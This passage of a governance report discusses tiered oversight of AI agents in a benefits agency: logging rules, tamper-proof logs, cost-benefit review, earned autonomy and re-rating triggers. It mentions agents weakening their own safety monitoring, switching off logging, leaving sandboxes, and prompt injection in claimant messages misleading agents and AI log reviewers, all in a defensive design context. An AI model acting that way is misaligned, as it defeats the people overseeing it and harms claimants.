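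The memo requires agencies to keep logs searchable for at least six months, but Level 3, the highest new level they have to reach, requires only three. Level 3 also requires an inventory of 90% of a system's equipment and software, and logs from 90% of what is in the inventory, so a system could qualify with logs from only 81% of its components.

Inventories may be missing or incomplete. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that only 15 of 22 agencies had established an inventory of their networked devices two years after the deadline. An organisation that measures logging only for registered AI agents could report excellent coverage while an unregistered agent runs without any log.

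GovCIO Media & Research's *OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security* reports an objection from Chris Henderson, chief information security officer at the security company Huntress, that risk-based logging may create blind spots. He said a vulnerable system might fall outside the categories that get attention, and that every system needs "a baseline of auditability". He also criticised the old memo for ignoring how critical each system was. M-26-14 partly answers his objection, because its minimum applies to all of an agency's systems. But the extra attention goes to "high value assets" and systems rated High, so it depends on the ratings being right. In 2007, for example, the ratings would have put the FAA's procurement system ahead of its radar systems.

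Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected to the timing. CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* reports that OMB cancelled the old logging rules immediately, although CISA had 90 days to write guidance explaining the new ones. Leiserson, who served in the Biden administration, expected this to give agencies a reason not to budget for logging for six months or more. He has a good point, since OMB could have kept the old rules in force until the guidance was ready. An organisation rewriting its rules for AI agents can easily do so.

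CISA published the guidance, the Logging Reference Architecture, on 20 August, 90 days after the memo. Agencies' logging plans were due on 18 November, according to Edwards (2026) in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*. The plans go to OMB and CISA, and there appears to be no public record of how many agencies submitted one. The memo requires agencies to reach Level 1 by 18 December 2026 and Level 3 by early July 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the new approach works better.

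The architecture's main lesson also applies to AI agents. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* explains that an agency can collect every log it planned to and still find them useless in an incident because they arrive too late, have unreliable timestamps or contain only summaries.

### When the log is as sensitive as the files

A complete log of what Agent B reads would be a second copy of its case files, including the hidden addresses. Engineers often use logs to find faults, so more people might be able to open this copy than the originals. The log should therefore get the same High confidentiality rating as the files.

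Federal rules could further increase the number of people who can read the logs. M-26-14 requires agencies to make logs readily available to their top-level security centre and, within legal limits, to give them to CISA and the FBI on request after a suspected break-in. Such wide access makes sense for network traffic logs, but few of those people need to see the address of someone fleeing violence.

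The agency can avoid most of the copying by recording a pointer to each file, such as its number and version, instead of the file's contents. An investigator with permission to open the file can then see what the agent saw. M-21-31 used a similar idea for databases, where investigators can rerun a recorded query to find out which data someone took.

Pointers work only if the original stays available and unchanged. Agent B's log can point to case files if the case system keeps old versions, and the agent's summaries can be stored in that system too. A web page may change by the next day, so the agency has to save a copy of any page an agent reads. Tool call arguments can include passwords or access tokens, so the log should identify which credential the agent used without containing the credential.

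Deleting logs early would also reduce the risk of a leak, but a federal agency may not be allowed to. Fischer (2026), in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, explains how to decide whether the inputs, outputs and audit trails of AI are federal records. Agencies may dispose of federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The benefits agency should therefore settle the schedule before Agent B starts work, or it may have to keep sensitive text longer than it wants.

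### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Denying agents write access to their logs is not enough, because an agent could also switch off logging or change the rules that trigger alerts. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

OMB has withdrawn M-21-31, but its rules for protecting logs are still a good model. Young required agencies to:

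- send entries to a central system almost immediately
- back them up promptly, for example on media that nobody can overwrite
- let only people with a job-related need view or change log files, and record who looks at them
- check the files for unauthorized changes
- alert those responsible when logging stops unexpectedly, and investigate promptly.

To detect changes to a log file, software calculates its hash, a short string that acts as a fingerprint. Altering one entry changes the hash. The agency has to store the hashes where the agent can't access them, because an agent that could edit both the log and its hash could hide the change by replacing the old hash with a new one.

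For Agent C, an alert about missing logs may come too late. The payment system could refuse any payment that has no matching log entry, which would stop the agent whenever its logging failed. Logging failures would also delay legitimate payments, so this rule is worth using only in Tier 3.

Using AI to read the logs gives attackers another opening, because an instruction planted in a claimant's message would appear in the log and could mislead the AI reviewer as well as the agent. According to Help Net Security, CISA's architecture permits AI in log analysis but treats its output as derived data rather than an authoritative record. It also calls for people to review any action with material operational, legal or privacy consequences. An officer could therefore use AI to choose which of Agent C's entries to read first, then check a random sample of the rest for anything the AI missed.

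### Requirements for each tier

In the table below, the Tier 1 retention periods are M-26-14's minimum, and the Tier 3 periods come from M-21-31. The other requirements are inferences. Logs at every tier include all six items from the first table, with pointers in place of sensitive text. No agent can change its log or logging settings.

| Tier | Keep | Review | Alert someone when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
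| 1 | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 | A random sample each month | Logging stops, or the agent tries to leave its sandbox |
| 2 | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 | A random sample each week, and every action that a control blocked | Also when the agent's tools, permissions or activity change unexpectedly |
| 3 | Searchable for 12 months, retrievable for 30 | A daily comparison with the live system's own records, and a weekly sample read by someone outside the agent's team | Also when a dangerous sequence of actions begins, with someone on duty who can stop the agent |
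| Not permitted | As for Tier 3 | Every attempt | Anyone tries to run the deployment or take the forbidden action |

How long an agency should keep a log depends partly on how long the harm takes to surface. A claimant will probably notice a missing payment within weeks, while a leaked address might lead to violence years later. The agency could therefore keep Agent B's pointers for longer than 30 months, provided it also keeps the files they point to. Keeping the pointers adds little risk because they contain no addresses.

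A full set of entries can still be useless, so the agency should test its logs as it tests its other controls. Twice a year, someone outside Agent C's team could pick an old change of bank details and try to reconstruct it from the log alone. If they can't find the message that led to the change, the agency should fix the log before it has to investigate a real theft.

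## When should an agent move to a looser or stricter tier?

Every control Tier 3 adds, from a second approver to 30 months of logs, uses the benefits agency's time or money, and claimants may wait longer for their payments. Stricter oversight is justified only if the harm it prevents outweighs these burdens. That balance can change as an agent builds up a record or gains new tools.

### What a tier that is too strict costs

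FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, shows how slow approval can become. FedRAMP (2025) says it was "operating in crisis" in late 2024, when final authorization took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. A new provider could expect the whole process to take two to three years. Only a little more than 350 services had completed it in 13 years.

For *Cloud Security*, GAO asked agencies what they spent on sponsoring a service, which means reviewing its security and being the first to authorize it. Nearly all the estimates were between $69,000 and $400,000 per service. Providers estimated their own costs at $300,000 to $3.7 million. Neither group had fully tracked its spending, and some providers left out labour, so the true costs could be higher.

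Costs like these can prevent useful work. If Agent A's drafts saved the benefits agency $30,000 a year in staff time, a $69,000 approval would take more than two years to pay for itself, and a sensible manager might not seek it. The lost savings would not appear in any audit because the agent would never have run.

By September 2025 FedRAMP had cut its final review to under 30 days. It moved nearly all its staff to the backlog, and reviewers began checking that agencies had the information to judge risk themselves, rather than trying to eliminate all risk. Much of the delay therefore came from how FedRAMP organised the work. GSA (2025), which runs FedRAMP, celebrated the faster times, but speed alone doesn't show whether weaker services now get through.

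Approving individual actions slows work too. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode, in which a second model screens the agent's actions, ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). Auto mode may not have caused the whole difference, because busy teams may have been more likely to adopt it.

### Staff who go around the rules

When approved tools are slow to arrive, people use unapproved ones. GAO found in 2019 that 15 of 24 federal agencies sometimes used cloud services that had not been authorized through FedRAMP. It counted 90 such services at one agency and 157 across the other 14. Nine agencies still reported using unauthorized services in early fiscal year 2023. Delay was one reason, but some services also met a special need or predated FedRAMP, and OMB did little to check compliance.

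Surveys suggest that the same thing is happening with AI:

- Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*, reports that 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation has not approved, against 34% of professionals in general.
- Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries. In workplaces with poor access to approved tools, 64% of enthusiastic AI users had used personal logins for work, and 70% had used AI without their manager knowing.
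- Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study in which only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees at over 90% regularly used personal AI tools for work.
- Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, and almost half admitted to using AI inappropriately at work.

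These figures are mostly self-reported and cover AI tools in general, so they don't show how many staff run unapproved agents. Google sponsored the Public First survey, and Butler works for Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to professionals. Both companies benefit if employers buy more approved AI. But the surveys agree that unapproved use is common, and Butler's explanation is plausible, since official approval is slow and consumer tools are available immediately.

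An unapproved tool has no tier. If Agent B spends nine months waiting for approval, a caseworker with a backlog might paste a case file into a personal chatbot account. That would send the hidden address outside the agency with no sandbox, log or reviewer in place. Butler argues that bans make this behaviour harder to detect, and recommends combining technical blocks with approved tools that meet the same need.

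Owners tend to underrate the risk of their systems, but the people who approve those systems may overrate it, because an official is more likely to be blamed for an incident than for a delay. Brookings lists a risk-averse culture among the obstacles to federal use of AI. An organisation therefore needs a way to challenge tiers that are too strict as well as those that are too loose.

### A break-even rule

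For a single type of action, stricter oversight pays when:

p × L × Δd > Δc

Here p is the chance that the action contains a harmful error, L is the loss if the error goes through, Δd is the added share of errors that the stricter oversight catches, and Δc is its added cost per action.

Suppose one action in 1,000 contains a harmful error, an officer's review catches an extra 60% of errors, and each review costs $2 (three minutes at $40 an hour). Review then saves money if a typical error would cost more than $2 ÷ (0.001 × 0.6), or about $3,300.

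The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. All the numbers are illustrative except the last Δd, which comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.

| Type of review | p | Δd | Δc | Break-even loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An officer reads the request | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | $2.00 | $3,333 |
| The same, but the officer also wrongly refuses 10% of good requests, at $10 each | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | $3.00 | $5,000 |
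| An officer telephones the claimant for 10 minutes | 1 in 100 | 0.6 | $6.67 | $1,111 |
| An inattentive officer reads the request after an AI screener | 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 | $2.00 | $333,333 |

Under these assumptions, the agency should not review each $400 payment into an established account, because a notice and a day's delay are enough. Calling claimants about changes to their bank details is worthwhile if a thief would otherwise receive two $640 payments before anyone noticed.

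The last row shows why Δd has to measure the *added* share of errors caught. After an AI screener has checked the work, an inattentive officer's approval adds almost nothing, and the agency would do better to spend the money on making the officer's review more effective.

### Where the rule fails

A one-in-a-billion chance of losing $3.3 billion has the same expected cost as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $3,300, so the rule would justify the same $2 review for both. But the agency could absorb the smaller loss every week, while the larger one might stop all its payments. Also, nobody can reliably estimate a one-in-a-billion chance. For rare catastrophes, capping the possible loss or prohibiting the action is better than calculating whether a review is worth $2.

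Even for ordinary errors, p is often unknown. If it could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the break-even loss in the basic example could be anywhere from $333 to $333,333. The agency can then turn the calculation around and ask how common errors would have to be for review to pay:

p > Δc ÷ (L × Δd)

If an error would cost $20,000, review is worthwhile when the agent's error rate is 1 in 6,000 or higher. The agency can drop the review once it can rule out a rate that high, even if it doesn't know the exact rate. It can't rule that out for a new agent, so the review should stay.

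The rule also treats each action separately, although an agent's errors often occur in clusters. An agent with a 1-in-1,000 error rate might make one mistake in every thousand payments, or it might work perfectly for months and then misdirect a thousand payments in a row after a faulty update. The average is the same, but the second pattern could overwhelm the agency. Reviewers' errors can cluster too, since an officer fooled by one convincing forgery may approve every copy of it.

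Finally, a manager who applies the rule will naturally count the agency's own losses, but L also has to include losses to other people. If a claimant's rent money goes to a stranger, the agency may lose $640, but the claimant may lose a home. For Agent B, the worst loss is someone's life, and a manager should not be able to trade that against a few dollars of reviewing time. The agency should therefore let the tier set the minimum oversight, and use the break-even rule only to decide on extra oversight against losses that money can largely repair.

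### Autonomy earned through a record

In their companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues recommend "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation relaxes its approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They say developers should base these decisions on performance data instead of fixing the level of autonomy in advance. The principle doesn't specify how long an agent's record must be or how few failures it may contain, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that governance frameworks aren't yet adapted to this approach.

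An agent's tier depends on how much harm an error could do, though a good record can show that errors are unlikely. Agent C could divert as much money after a perfect year as on its first day. The agency should start a new agent with more oversight than its tier requires, and relax the extra controls as the record improves. For example, officers could approve all of Agent C's payments for the first few weeks, then only changes of bank details and first payments into new accounts. The agency should move an agent to a looser tier only if the possible harm falls, such as when it removes Agent C's ability to release payments.

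In practice, people often relax their oversight without any formal test. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for newer users.

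Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That may be partly true, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety monitoring. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who trusted the agent may also have been more likely to keep using it for 750 sessions, so the figures don't prove that experience changed anyone's behaviour.

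When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. But Anthropic used a model to judge whether the tasks had succeeded, and an agent can do something unsafe while completing a task.

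Anthropic advises policymakers to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, rather than require human approval of every action, which would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This is good advice for most programming because, as Anthropic notes, people can test the work before releasing it. It is less suitable for Agent C's riskiest actions, because once the money has gone, it is too late for an officer to intervene.

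### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Agent C submits 120 requests a day that need an officer's review, so it could build up a record at this speed:

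| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time for Agent C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 2 hours |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2.5 working days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 weeks |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About a year |

The first row assumes an eight-hour day. The agency would need 18,000 error-free trials, or about 30 weeks, to rule out the 1-in-6,000 error rate that would justify reviewing a $20,000 action. A single error raises the upper bound on the error rate after n trials from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the agency would then need about 28,000 trials in total.

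These calculations assume that someone would notice every failure. If officers catch only 60% of errors, 3,000 apparently clean trials rule out only a failure rate above about 1 in 600. The agency should also count fraudulent changes that Agent C proposed and an officer refused as failures by the agent, because they would have gone through without the officer.

The trials must also resemble the work that the agent will do with less oversight. Ten thousand successful lookups show very little about whether Agent C can safely change bank details, and 3,000 ordinary messages show nothing about prompt injection if none of them contained an attack. The agency can plant attacks to test this, though a real attacker may try something new. Also, 3,000 payments from one batch are not independent trials, because a single misunderstanding could affect them all. Counting separate days or types of case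 would give a more accurate and much smaller n.

For the worst harms, an agent's clean record may never be long enough to justify a looser tier. To show that Agent B leaks a hidden address in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, the agency would need 300,000 summaries without a leak. At 200 a day, that would take six years, and the model would change long before then. Removing the addresses from the files would provide more protection within a week.

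### Events that should trigger a new rating

An agent's record and rating apply only to the version they were based on. Hsu and colleagues propose a record for banks' agents that lists the changes that would void it. These include a new area of work, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, new ways to delegate, and a change of model that could alter tested behaviour. The table below adapts their list and adds other events. The responses in the table are inferences.

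| Event | Example | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New tool or wider permission | Agent B gains access to email | Block the tool until someone rates the agent again |
| New data source | Agent A starts reading claimants' letters | Rate data sensitivity and untrusted content again before connecting it |
| New purpose or group of people | Agent C starts handling pensions | Full new rating |
| New model version or instructions | The provider retires the old model | Repeat the safety tests and start a new record |
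| New link to another agent | Agent B can send requests to Agent C | Rate the two agents together |
| Removed or weakened control | A developer turns off the hold on new accounts | Stop the affected actions until the control works |
| Ineffective approval | Officers approve nearly everything in two seconds | Treat the actions as unsupervised |
| Incident | A payment goes to a stranger | Tighten oversight at once, then investigate |
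| Near miss reported by the team | Staff notice a wrong account number in time | Investigate, without an automatic move to a stricter tier |

The last row is more lenient so that teams keep reporting near misses.

Many updates don't need a full review. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void the record from those that require partial retesting and those that have no effect. The distinction matters because people avoid burdensome reviews. OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), a page of comments on a draft NIST guide, includes Walter Houser's comment on the rule that agencies had to reauthorize a system after a "significant change". NIST had not defined the term, and Houser wrote that many agencies had decided that no change needed to count as significant. But he also opposed the draft's examples of significant changes, which he considered routine, because agencies might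 delay valuable upgrades to avoid a review.

Both of his concerns are reasonable. The agency can address them by basing triggers on plain facts, such as a new tool, and making most reviews quick. Every day, software should compare each agent's live permissions, model and instructions with the approved versions, so the agency doesn't depend on the owner to declare a change.

FedRAMP has had a similar problem with changes to cloud services. Approval of a significant change took 4 to 12 months, according to a trade group that FedRAMP quotes. FedRAMP now lets providers notify agencies of a change instead of asking permission first. This is sensible for a security fix that would otherwise wait months. But if the provider of Agent C's model can change its service without the agency's approval, the agency needs to run its own tests when it is notified and, if the provider allows it, keep using the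 old version until the new one passes.

### From three-year reviews to ongoing authorization

Federal agencies once had to reauthorize their systems every three years. A system could change completely between reviews, and officials could spend a lot of time reviewing one that had barely changed. After OMB told NIST to provide a process for more continuous decisions, *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) explained how agencies could make the transition. NIST later included the guidance in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018).

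Under ongoing authorization, the authorizing official reviews a system's risk at agreed intervals or after particular events, using nearly current security information. At each review, the official decides whether the remaining risk is still acceptable. The authorization has a review frequency instead of an end date, according to *Ongoing Authorization*, a guide from the US software company Rise8.

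This suits AI agents much better than a review every three years, but it depends on good monitoring. Without it, an authorization with no end date can become permanent permission that nobody checks. Agencies were slow to switch, according to GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule*.

FedRAMP's 2026 rules require "Ongoing Certification", and a provider that fails to do the required monitoring loses its certification. As a simpler, optional safeguard, Hsu and colleagues suggest automatically revoking an agent's record after a set number of days unless someone validates it again.

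The benefits agency could combine these methods by reviewing an agent after every trigger and letting its authorization expire, perhaps after 90 days in Tier 3 and a year in Tier 1. When Agent C's authorization expires, each of its payments should need an officer's approval until the review is complete. Stopping the agent could leave claimants without money because the agency missed a review.

### Who should decide?

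The authority to tighten an agent's oversight should be separate from the authority to loosen it. An officer on duty, a security analyst or an automatic monitor should be able to tighten it immediately, because a day of unnecessary caution usually does less harm than a day of diverted payments. Loosening it should require evidence and, like any exception to a default tier, independent approval.

The evidence should be stronger where the possible harm is greater. Hsu and colleagues describe three levels of assurance, which the agency could require for Tiers 1, 2 and 3 respectively: a named owner attests to the agent's documents and settings, the organisation tests the agent, or a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. An independent assessor would be excessive for Agent A, but Agent C's manager should not be the only person to judge whether Agent C can move to a looser tier.

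If many people can tighten oversight and only one can loosen it, agents will tend to accumulate controls, and the agency could end up with a backlog like FedRAMP's. The person who decides requests to loosen oversight should therefore have a deadline, such as ten working days, and give written reasons for a refusal. If the deadline passes, the request should go to a more senior official while the stricter rules stay in force. Each year, the agency should recheck a random sample of Tier 3 agents for controls that no longer prevent enough harm to justify their burden.
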